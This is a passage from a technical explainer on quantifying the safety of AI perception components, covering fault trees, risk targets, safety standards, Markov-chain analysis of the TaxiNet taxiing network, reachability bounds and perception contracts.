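A fault tree for an automated Renault Mégane shows how such a difference can arise. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the tree's basic events probabilities between one in 10,000 and two in 1,000, based on experiments under nominal conditions. One hazard is that the control software departs from the speed limit or the planned path, and the most critical scenario for it is a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross. Probabilities from nominal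 conditions may be far too low in that scenario.

An analyst can carry such doubts through the tree by replacing the single figure with a distribution. Suppose that the delivery company's best guess for the detector is still one miss in 1,000, but that it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A lognormal distribution with a median of 10⁻³ and an error factor of 10 represents this, giving a 5 per cent chance that the rate is below one in 10,000 and a 5 per cent chance that it is above one in 100. The corresponding range for collisions is one in 5,000 years to one in 100 years. The high values pull the average miss rate up to 2.7 in 1,000, so the uncertainty alone raises the expected number of collisions from 1.1 to about 2.8 per 1,000 years.

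### From a tolerable risk to a target for the AI

Engineers can also work backwards through the same tree. Dong and colleagues do this for their underwater vehicle, where the top event is the loss of a safe distance to the equipment it inspects. They start from a tolerable probability for the top event, then try different probabilities for the basic events to see which ones matter and to find a practical set. The misclassification probability in that set becomes the reliability target for the neural network. If the network misses this target, the engineers retrain and reassess it or improve another part of the vehicle.

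For the delivery vehicle, let *T* be the tolerable number of collisions a year and *d* the number of obstacles. The detector's miss rate then has to satisfy

*p*(detector) ≤ (*T*/*d* − *p*(brakes)) / *p*(guard)

| Tolerable collisions per vehicle | Per obstacle | Detector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 in 1,000 years (as with the human driver) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 5,000 years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10,000 |
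| 1 in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁶ | None |

The current detector, which misses one in 1,000, would meet the target in the first row. To meet the target in the second row, the company needs either a detector ten times better or a guard that fails one time in 1,000. In the last row, brake failures alone account for all the risk the target allows, so improving the AI cannot meet the target.

Somebody has to choose *T*, because the tree does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators use. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, a test that takes the cost of further reductions into account. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. US regulators ask whether a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the fourth principle, minimum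 endogenous mortality, a new system must not significantly increase the risk to the reference group, the people with the lowest natural death rate.

Dong and colleagues expect most targets for AI to come from comparison with people. Proposed targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. Such comparisons require records of how well people did the job. For underwater inspection, Dong and colleagues found few figures on the divers and remote operators whom the vehicle would replace, and they urge the industry to collect this data.

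Civil aviation's best-known safety target comes from a rough backward calculation. According to AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on aircraft systems, large aircraft had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a target of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour. An analyst who calculates such a figure with a fault tree should be suspicious of it. NASA calls top-event probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" because they generally mean that the analyst has overlooked a likelier way for the event to happen.

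The integrity levels of IEC 61508 are targets too. Engineers compare the risk without a safeguard to the tolerable risk, and the gap determines the level that the safeguard must reach. The standard's table has one column for failures per demand, which applies only to functions that have to act at most once a year, and another for failures per hour, which applies to functions that act more often. The detector has to act 100 times a year and fails once in 1,000 demands, so it misses 0.1 obstacles a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of the calendar year. That is just outside level 1, the lowest, although someone who used the column for failures per demand by mistake would put the detector at level 2. The guard has to act only once in ten years, so the column for failures per demand applies, and the guard reaches level 1.

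### What the standards accept as evidence

Whether a developer can use a failure rate for the AI as part of a safety argument depends on the industry:

| Document | Main requirement | Numerical failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general | An integrity level for each safety function, with stricter development methods at higher levels | A target for the whole function; statistical tests of software count as evidence |
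| ISO 26262, road vehicles | An integrity level from A to D for each hazard | Targets for random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Evidence that the vehicle is safe enough even when nothing is faulty | Developers may set numerical criteria, usually for the vehicle |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | A structured argument for safety, kept up to date after release | No set figure; developers may argue from figures |
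| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI derived from those of the vehicle, control of the training data, and an argument that the requirements are met | No set figure; a requirement may be numerical |
| DO-178C, aircraft software | Development objectives that depend on how severe a failure would be | No failure rate follows from meeting the objectives |
| EASA concept paper (2024), machine learning in aviation | A safety assessment and control of the learning process | A quantified limit on how much performance may drop on new data |

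Standards for conventional software mostly set a numerical target for the whole function or for the hardware, and rely on a disciplined development process for the code. DO-178C states that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this approach by citing its record. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

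That record gives less support to a learned detector, because the detector has no complete requirements to implement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, makes the related point that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it will learn. Good development practice is therefore weaker evidence for a learned component than for hand-written code, and the argument has to rely more on measured performance. This may be why EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks in its concept paper for a number that DO-178C does not require.

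Developers sometimes fill the gap with a hardware figure. Dai and Kantarci took their budget of 100 FIT from ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at level B and applied it, in their word, "notionally" to the whole car, including its software. The budget can help a team divide up its work, but meeting it does not mean that the car has met an ISO 26262 target for perception software.

### Whether software has a failure probability

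All the arithmetic so far assumes that the detector has a probability of failure. Khlaaf argues that this assumption suits hardware. Electrical parts fail at random, because of radiation for instance, and engineers can measure how often parts of a given type do so. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of its design, as when two parts of a program access the same variable at the wrong moment, and such a fault can be fixed only by changing the design. Khlaaf concludes that fault trees and failure mode analysis are unsuitable for AI, since estimating random failures does not uncover design faults.

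Leveson shares this objection and adds another: "Software-related accidents are usually caused by flawed requirements". Daniels and Tudor quote this remark and give an example. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers that help to slow the aircraft. The software met its requirements, which allowed these to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. In a fault tree, a box marked "software fails" would correctly have had a probability near zero, but the aircraft would still have overrun the runway. *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides by Leveson, attributes wasted effort in safety work partly to a focus on technical components alone and to the assumption that systems stay the same throughout their lifetime. Slides from AVIATE (2024), a research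 project at the University of Illinois, state that probabilistic risk assessment "doesn't work for software".

The standard reply, that even a fixed program meets unpredictable inputs, comes from Ladkin and Littlewood, whose 2016 paper Daniels and Tudor set out to rebut. Dong and colleagues express the idea as a formula for an image classifier:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of meeting x in use. The integral runs over all possible inputs. All the randomness comes from Op(x), because I(x) is fixed once training ends.

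The formula also shows how easily the number changes with operating conditions. Suppose that the delivery vehicle's detector misses one obstacle in 100 at dusk and one in 10,000 in daylight. If a tenth of the obstacles appear at dusk, it misses 1.1 in 1,000 overall. If that share rises to three tenths in winter, the overall rate nearly triples to 3.1 in 1,000, even though the software hasn't changed.

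Daniels and Tudor dispute the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run, because many programs carry information from one run to the next and their surroundings change. They give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They concede that the assumption may be reasonable for a simple interlock with no memory. A classifier with fixed weights that judges each picture separately has no memory either, so it fits the assumption better than most conventional software, at least while its operational profile stays the same. An object tracker or a language-model agent that builds on its own earlier outputs fits it much less well.

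Nuclear engineers already include software failures in fault trees, although the dispute continues. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes a method for doing this in digital control systems with several redundant parts. The alternative in Khlaaf's paper still uses probability. It rates each hazard by its likelihood and severity within an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. An analyst needs much the same description to define Op(x). The two sides still disagree about which events should have a probability. Khlaaf would assign one to the hazard, while users of fault trees also assign one to the component's error.

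For a known defect in ordinary code, Khlaaf and Leveson have the better case. Teaching slides from the University of Glasgow advise against assigning probabilities in a software fault tree, because anyone who finds a path to failure should remove it. At Tempe, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed. A box marked "detector misses pedestrian" would not have covered that defect, and an engineer who had added a box for it should have corrected the code instead of estimating how often it would matter. With a trained detector, engineers may know that it misses one obstacle in 1,000 without knowing which one it will miss next. Retraining changes these errors without eliminating them, so engineers cannot remove the path to failure and need a probability for it.

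## Modelling an AI component inside a feedback loop

The fault tree for the delivery vehicle treats each obstacle as a separate demand and gives the detector a single probability of missing it. This suits a component that acts occasionally and starts afresh each time. But a component that steers is part of a feedback loop, because its output changes what it observes next. If it steers an aircraft two metres to the left, it takes its next picture from there, and may estimate the aircraft's position more or less accurately from that picture.

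Suppose each steering error moves an aircraft 3 metres sideways, on a taxiway that extends 8 metres on either side of its centre line. Six errors that alternate between left and right never take the aircraft more than 3 metres from the line. If three errors to the left come first, the aircraft leaves the taxiway before the three to the right can bring it back. The error rate is the same in both cases, and an ordinary fault tree can't represent the difference because a cut set lists events without their order.

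### Dynamic risk assessment

Dynamic risk assessment methods include time in the analysis. In a dynamic event tree, a simulator runs the system forward in time and splits the run into branches whenever a component might change state. For example, a brake failure two seconds before an obstacle is on a different branch from a failure one second before it. The number of branches grows quickly, so analysts usually discard those below a chosen probability.

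A Markov model reduces the number of cases by merging all the branches that reach the same state. The analyst divides the possible positions, speeds and component conditions into a finite number of cells, and gives the probability of moving from each cell to every other in one time step. This requires the Markov property, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend on the current cell and not on how the system reached it.

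Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures*, apply such a model to a simulated self-driving car approaching a stationary vehicle. They simulate several starting points in each cell and count how many arrive in each other cell two-thirds of a second later. They combine these fractions with the chance that the brakes lose half or three quarters of their force, then work backwards from the collision to the sequences that lead to it. In the original design, the car started braking when it was 1.3 seconds behind the other vehicle, and any brake fault led to a collision. With a gap of two seconds, no sequence above the cut-off probability remained. (They entered an hourly failure rate as the probability for each two-thirds of a second, which overstates it 5,400 times, so their figures serve only to rank the sequences.)

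The method is well established for hardware, but *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026), a review of 95 papers, concludes that industrial practice lags behind AI-driven systems and needs to use the method more. For an AI component, the difficulty is finding the transition probabilities. Hejase and colleagues could take a failure rate for brakes from the literature, but a neural network's errors depend on the images from its camera.

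### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, solve this problem for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

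The first step is to divide the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states, which combine five bands of position (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) with three of heading (straight, left and right). An aircraft more than 8 metres from the line, or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it, is in an error state, and the analysis stops there.

The second step removes the camera and the network from the model altogether. A table replaces them, giving the probability of each estimate for each true state. To fill it, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight, the network labelled 4,748 straight, 2,139 left and 148 right. Dividing by 7,035 gives the first row:

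| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second table does the same for position. When the aircraft is in the central band, the network's estimate is central with probability 0.842, near right with 0.148 and near left with 0.010. The size of the tables depends only on the number of states and estimates, so the method works equally well for a network with a thousand parameters or a billion.

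The third step joins the tables to the controller and to a simple model of how the aircraft moves. Let α(*s*, *y*) be the table's probability of estimate *y* in true state *s*, let *g*(*y*) be the controller's action, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the aircraft takes action *a* in state *s*. The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ in one step is

P(*s*, *s*′) = Σ_y α(*s*, *y*) × [*f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′]

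The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum collects every estimate that would take the aircraft to *s*′. This notation follows Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a later study of the same system. (Their printed formula leaves the current state out of *f*, evidently by mistake, since where the aircraft ends up depends on where it was.)

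Take an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight. It carries straight on if the network gets both estimates right, which has probability 0.842 × 0.675. It also does so if the network wrongly places it to the right of the line and pointing left, because the controller then takes it to be on its way back. Adding this and one other, very unlikely combination gives

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614

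The same sum for the other actions gives 0.266 for a right turn and 0.121 for a left turn.

In the published code, a mistaken right turn puts the aircraft in the near-right band, pointing right, a heading the network recognises only about half the time. From there, the aircraft straightens up with probability 0.764, continues to the far right with probability 0.199, and turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past 35 degrees and into an error state. After a mistaken left turn, it straightens up with probability 0.972. When the aircraft is pointing straight, TaxiNet's most common mistake is to label it as pointing left, which makes the controller turn right, into a state where the network performs much worse. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent does not reflect this pattern.

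Finally, the analyst calculates the chance of reaching an error state within a given number of steps. From a centred, straight start, no error is possible in the first step. The chance of turning too far by the end of the second step is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.0098. The aircraft can first leave the taxiway on the third step, with a probability of about 0.009, almost all of it on the right. For longer journeys, the analyst puts the transition probabilities into a matrix **P** and the starting probabilities into a row vector **x**, and **xP**ᴴ gives the probability of each state after *H* steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

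The model can give the probability that an aircraft reaches an error state, even though none of the 11,108 images shows an aircraft in one. It does this by combining mistakes that are common in the images with the movements those mistakes cause.

### Bright and dark taxiways

TaxiNet's tables combine results from images taken in different light. Watson and colleagues separated the bright images from the dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Among bright images of a centred aircraft pointing straight, it labelled 964 correctly and 44 as centred but pointing left. Among the dark ones, the figures were 499 and 621. The probability of 0.304 in the first row of the heading table is therefore an average over bright images, where this mistake is fairly rare, and dark images, where it is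 very common.

They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the chance of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each. They also built a "pooled" chain, which draws the light at random at each step, in the same proportions as the full set of images. Each figure is a worst case over starting positions. In the first column of results, the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting centred and straight. In the second, it has at least a 0.9 probability of starting within 4.8 metres of the line, at any heading within 35 degrees.

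| Light in the two stretches | Centred and straight start | Start within 4.8 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the figure for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and little more than half the figure for one that taxis in the dark. It is still a reasonable average. The network's overall accuracy implies that about 57 per cent of the images were dark, and a fleet that made 57 per cent of its journeys in the dark would average about 0.33. But an operator with only the pooled figure would probably reject the system or try to improve it in all conditions, and would not see that restricting it to daylight cuts the risk by nine tenths. The same problem could exist within the bright images,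 for instance if the network did badly on wet tarmac, and splitting the data would reveal this only if somebody had labelled the images for it.

The order of the lighting conditions also matters. An aircraft that starts at an awkward angle is more likely to recover if the first stretch is bright, which would explain why dark-then-bright is much worse than bright-then-dark in the second column.

The effect of order is larger in the study's other example, a simulated model racing car that steers by laser scanner. From a good start, the car fails with a worst-case probability of 0.338 over four left-hand bends and 0.069 over four right-hand ones, and it never fails on straights alone. For a right bend, two straights and a left bend, the calculated figure is 0.514. Spreading the earlier risks evenly, at about 0.10 per left bend and 0.02 per right bend, would give only about 0.11. The calculated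 risk is probably higher because the car arrives at the left bend in a bad position. Starting on the right-hand side of the track raises the figure for four left bends from 0.338 to 0.804.

Watson and colleagues advise taking their high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the absolute figures.

### A bound for journeys of unknown length

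An aircraft may taxi for far more than 40 steps, and the analyst may not know in advance how many. Watson and colleagues give a rule for this case. The analyst first chooses a condition on the starting probabilities, such as "the aircraft is centred with probability at least 0.9". The condition has to pass two tests. From any start that satisfies it, one stretch must lead to an error with probability at most ε. And if the aircraft gets through the stretch without an error, its new position probabilities must satisfy the same condition. Then, for *k* stretches,

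P(error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

The formula doesn't require the stretches to be independent, although it has the same form as the one for *k* independent failures. The second test ensures that an aircraft that has survived so far still meets the condition when it starts the next stretch, so its chance of surviving that stretch is again at least 1 − ε.

They illustrate the rule with a system that has two working states and an error state:

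| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The condition is that neither working state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start therefore puts 0.7 on state 1, the more dangerous state, and 0.3 on state 2. The chance of an error is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues report 0.15, which would be correct only if the probability of state 1 were capped at 0.5. The example does pass the second test. After a surviving run from the worst start, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, and from the opposite extreme they are 0.37 and 0.63.

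The slip makes the bound invalid. Over two stretches, the true worst-case probability is 0.301. With ε = 0.17, the rule gives a fairly tight bound of 0.311, but with ε = 0.15 it gives 0.278, which is below the true value.

For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues find a condition that works with ε = 0.01. The bound is then 0.096 for ten stretches and 0.63 for a hundred. If the light can switch between bright and dark in any order, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound reaches 0.97 after ten stretches. For two stretches it is 0.518, which is lower than the 0.551 in the earlier table because the condition excludes some of the starts that the table included. For the racing car on straights, ε is zero, so within the model it can drive straight for ever without an error. For any larger ε, the bound approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, and only a smaller ε slows this.

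### Assumptions about the errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are representative, independent samples of what the camera will see in each state. The calculated risk is too low if the people who collected the images avoided rain and glare, and too high if they sought out difficult images to test the network. A set in which 57 per cent of the images are dark overstates the risk for an airport that operates only by day.

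They also assume that this distribution of images stays fixed. Fresh paint on the centre line could make TaxiNet more accurate than the table implies, and snow could make it less accurate. Since a network usually does worse on images unlike its training images, changes after testing are more likely to make the calculated risk too low than too high.

The Markov chain also assumes that, given the true state, errors at different steps are independent. If an aircraft stays centred and straight for ten steps, the model makes ten independent draws from the same row of the table.

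This assumption can bias the result in either direction, depending on how many errors it takes to cause harm. It makes the risk look too low if only a run of errors causes an accident, as in the earlier emergency brake example, and too high if a single error is enough. For example, a detector that errs on one picture in ten has a 0.65 chance of at least one error in ten pictures if its errors are independent, but only a 0.1 chance if each error persists through all ten. TaxiNet's aircraft has to make at least two bad moves to reach an error state and can correct the first one, so assuming independence probably makes its risk look too low.

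Safety metrics often make the same assumption that errors in different frames are independent. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) calculates the chance of a collision as (1 − P_d)^*m*, where P_d is the chance of detecting the obstacle in one frame and *m* is the number of frames available before it is too late. But some errors last far too long to fit such a formula. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which a car's tracking software followed a non-existent object about 25 metres ahead for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. Even if the software had been wrong half the time, the chance of 39 independent errors in a row would have been about one in 550 billion.

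In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each gap between detections was short. Above a detection rate of about 75 per cent, detecting the vehicle more often did not reduce collisions further. Developers therefore need to measure how long the gaps last as well as how often they occur. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, notes that developers measure perception frame by frame, while hazards come from errors over a sequence of frames. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. The paper proposes writing a separate expression for each hazard that uses the errors in single frames to bound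 the probability of the hazardous sequence.

Language models have a feedback loop of their own, because they read their earlier outputs before producing the next one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors on a long task when their context contains their own earlier errors. Asking a model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this is possible only when the task does not depend on older turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that larger models have shown the same weakness, but that it disappears when a model reasons before answering.

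If an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 per cent afterwards, it makes about 2.5 errors on average over 100 steps, compared with one error at a constant rate of 1 per cent. The chance of at least one error is 63 per cent in both cases, so the difference matters only if harm increases with the number of errors.

An analyst can often repair a broken independence assumption by adding the missing information to the state, a remedy Hejase and colleagues mention for systems whose behaviour depends on their history. For TaxiNet, the extra variable could be the light, and for the agent, whether it has already made a mistake. But each addition multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer images for each row of the table.

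### Uncertainty in the table

Even if all the assumptions hold, the probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals for the chance of an error, using a program called FACT that carries the uncertainty in every entry through to the result. This was too slow to be practical. FACT could not get past a horizon of four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM, without the intervals, had handled 30 steps almost instantly.

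The analysis could get as far as four steps only by leaving out every kind of mistake that did not occur in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. With those mistakes included, it could reach only three steps, and only for the easier of the two error states. In the case where results with and without them could be compared, the intervals barely changed. Still, the absence of left-for-right mistakes in 2,101 left-heading images doesn't prove that their probability is zero, and a rare mistake has more chances to matter over a long journey.

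Alternatively, each cell of the table can hold an interval, and the program uses the worst value within it at every step. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested this approach on an emergency brake in a driving simulator. They used 181,000 images to estimate how often an object detector recognised a parked car at different distances. They then let the brake control a moving car in 500 separate runs, each starting 50 metres from the parked car at 20 metres a second. The moving car crashed in 330 runs, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95 per cent confidence.

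They could then compare the models' predictions with these crashes. The model of the car's movement was itself uncertain, so even a table of single estimates gave a range of probabilities, but that range never contained the true probability, whatever the width of the distance bands. Intervals for sampling error alone were enough only when the bands were narrow, because the detection rate changes within a band. For example, a detector that recognises 60 per cent of cars between 30 and 40 metres away may recognise 70 per cent at 30 metres and 50 per cent at 40. When Cleaveland and colleagues widened the intervals to cover this change as well, the range contained the true probability for every band width they tried.

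The amount of widening in these intervals comes from a curve fitted to the data, so the guarantee holds only if the real detection rate varies no more than the curve does. The 181,000 images also came from 500 approaches to the same car. Successive images in one approach look much alike, so they contain less information than the same number of independent images, and the sampling intervals are probably too narrow.

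Wide intervals can also make a bound useless. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, using a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. Their method could guarantee only a 0.036 probability of success with square cells one unit wide, but guaranteed 0.9998 for the same vehicle with cells half as wide. The low figure came from the worst-case treatment of large cells.

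Peper and colleagues also check whether a table still fits when conditions change. They collect new data, work out which error probabilities are plausible in each state, and calculate how likely these are to lie within the old intervals. The overall score is the median across all states. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and zero in ten environments with a large sensor bias. They excluded smaller biases because they could not be sure whether the old model still covered them, so the results don't show whether the test can detect gradual change. Because the score is a median, it can also be high even if the table is badly wrong in the few states that lead to an accident.

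Small cells and long horizons still require a lot of computation. Peper and colleagues' second example, a toy car that has to gain speed to climb a hill, has only two state variables, yet its model has about 23,000 transitions. They report guarantees only for starting points close to the top, with the car already moving fast. For larger systems, analysts can instead simulate the loop, using special techniques to sample rare trajectories, or use methods that don't need error rates.

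## Safety bounds that hold for any error within a stated limit

The calculations for TaxiNet start from how often the network errs. Control engineers often work out instead how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. This limit depends on the controller and the machinery, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing any error rates or assuming that errors are independent.

### A lane-keeping example

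An invented car has 0.9 metres to spare on either side of its lane. A camera and a neural network estimate its offset *x* from the centre, with an error *e*. Before the next estimate, the controller steers the car back by half the estimated offset, while wind pushes it sideways by *w*. The new offset is

*x*′ = *x* − ½(*x* + *e*) + *w* = ½*x* − ½*e* + *w*

Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most 0.4 metres and the wind moves the car by at most 0.1 metres per step. A car that starts in the centre can be at most 0.3 metres off after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.525 after three. Each of these ranges is a reachable set, which contains every position the car could have at that time. The ranges never extend more than 0.6 metres from the centre, because a car that is 0.6 metres off can be at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres off at the next step. The strip within 0.6 metres of the centre is therefore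 an invariant set, meaning that a car inside it cannot leave. Since the strip lies within the lane, the car never leaves its lane, whatever the order of the errors.

If *E* is the largest possible error and *W* the largest push from the wind, the strip extends *E* + 2*W* to either side. Setting this equal to 0.9 metres shows that the car stays in its lane with errors of up to 0.7 metres. With errors of 0.8 metres, all in the same direction as the wind, its offset would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94 metres, so it would leave the lane on the fourth step.

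A controller that corrects a fraction *k* of the estimated offset, up to all of it, keeps the car within *E* + *W*/*k*. Correcting more at each step therefore reduces the effect of the wind but not that of the camera's error.

### Reachability for learned perception

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to a taxiing system similar to TaxiNet. For each starting state, the method calculates the closest the aircraft could come to the runway's edge if the errors within a given band were as harmful as possible at every moment. If that distance is positive, no sequence of errors within the band can push the aircraft off the runway from that state.

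The bands were based on the network's errors on simulated runway images. With a band wide enough to contain 99.68 per cent of those errors, an aircraft that started on the centre line was guaranteed to stay safe for 20 seconds. The guarantee failed with a band that contained 99.7 per cent, but changing how strongly the controller reacted to each estimate restored it without retraining the network.

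The figure of 99.68 per cent is the share of individual estimates that fall within the band, not the probability of a safe journey. If the network makes ten estimates a second, it makes 200 in 20 seconds, and on average 0.64 of them fall outside the band. The proof does not cover a journey with even one such error, although many of these journeys would end safely.

In a second example, a simulated lunar rover drives with its headlights off to save energy, and the possible error in its estimated position grows every second. Lin and colleagues calculated how long it could drive before it had to switch the headlights on. They also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found, presumably because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

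Measured errors are a weak basis for an error band that must never be exceeded. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) removes the need to choose a band by replacing the camera with a generative model that produces images for each state. Software then bounds what the perception network and controller can do with any of those images. The paper tests the method on an emergency brake, with the range of distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, the software took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor to prove 6,536 cells safe and find a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. With colour images, the software settled more than 80 per cent in 550 hours.

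The guarantee applies to the generated images, and no proof extends it to images from a real camera. A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. In about ten hours, the software proved 120 cells safe with a small network but only ten with a larger one that measured distance more than twice as accurately.

### Perception contracts

A single error band treats every situation alike, but a network may estimate distance well at 10 metres and badly at 100. A perception contract is a rule M that gives a set of acceptable estimates M(*x*) for each true state *x*. It has to meet two conditions:

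- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(*x*).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if it receives any estimate in M(*x*) at every step.

For the lane-keeping car, M(*x*) could be the set of values within 0.7 metres of *x*. The earlier calculation proves correctness, and only conformance depends on the network, so engineers can test the network separately from the car.

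Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, test conformance by sampling. If a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent samples conform, then with confidence 1 − δ the true fraction *p* satisfies

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

The engineers need about 34,500 samples to reduce the gap to one percentage point with 99.9 per cent confidence, and a hundred times as many to make it ten times smaller. The formula assumes that they fix the contract before collecting the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses for the test, so the result is somewhat too favourable.

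The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Whenever the proof failed, the algorithm removed the lighting conditions in which the estimates were worst and fitted a new contract. It excluded very dim and very bright light, as well as a range of sun angles at which glare hid the runway markings. The final contract was meant to hold for at least 90 per cent of estimates. In 30 new simulated landings under the permitted conditions, 410 of about 30,000 estimates broke it, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, although one left the range of positions that the proof allowed. Eight of ten runs under the excluded conditions violated the requirement. The contract therefore separated good conditions from bad ones fairly well, but estimates broke it too often for it to guarantee a safe landing.

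A contract cannot be applied directly while a car is driving, because the car does not know its true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) solve this by reversing the contract. Given an estimate, they calculate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous one were true. For example, if a reading of 30 metres to the car in front could come from any distance between 24 and 33 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 24 metres.

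This preserves safety if the set always contains the true state and if an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second assumption is reasonable for braking but more doubtful for steering, because a car that steers away from one edge of its lane moves towards the other.

The correction was tested on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 (73 per cent) of the other 45 safe, and lengthened these journeys by 2.8 per cent on average compared with perfect perception.

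Another neural network, trained on recorded data, produced the set of possible states, which contained the true state in only 91.2 per cent of the test data. Miao and colleagues found true states outside the set in all 12 remaining unsafe scenarios. The controller also mattered, since one controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, even with the same perception networks and correction.

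### Barrier certificates for random disturbances

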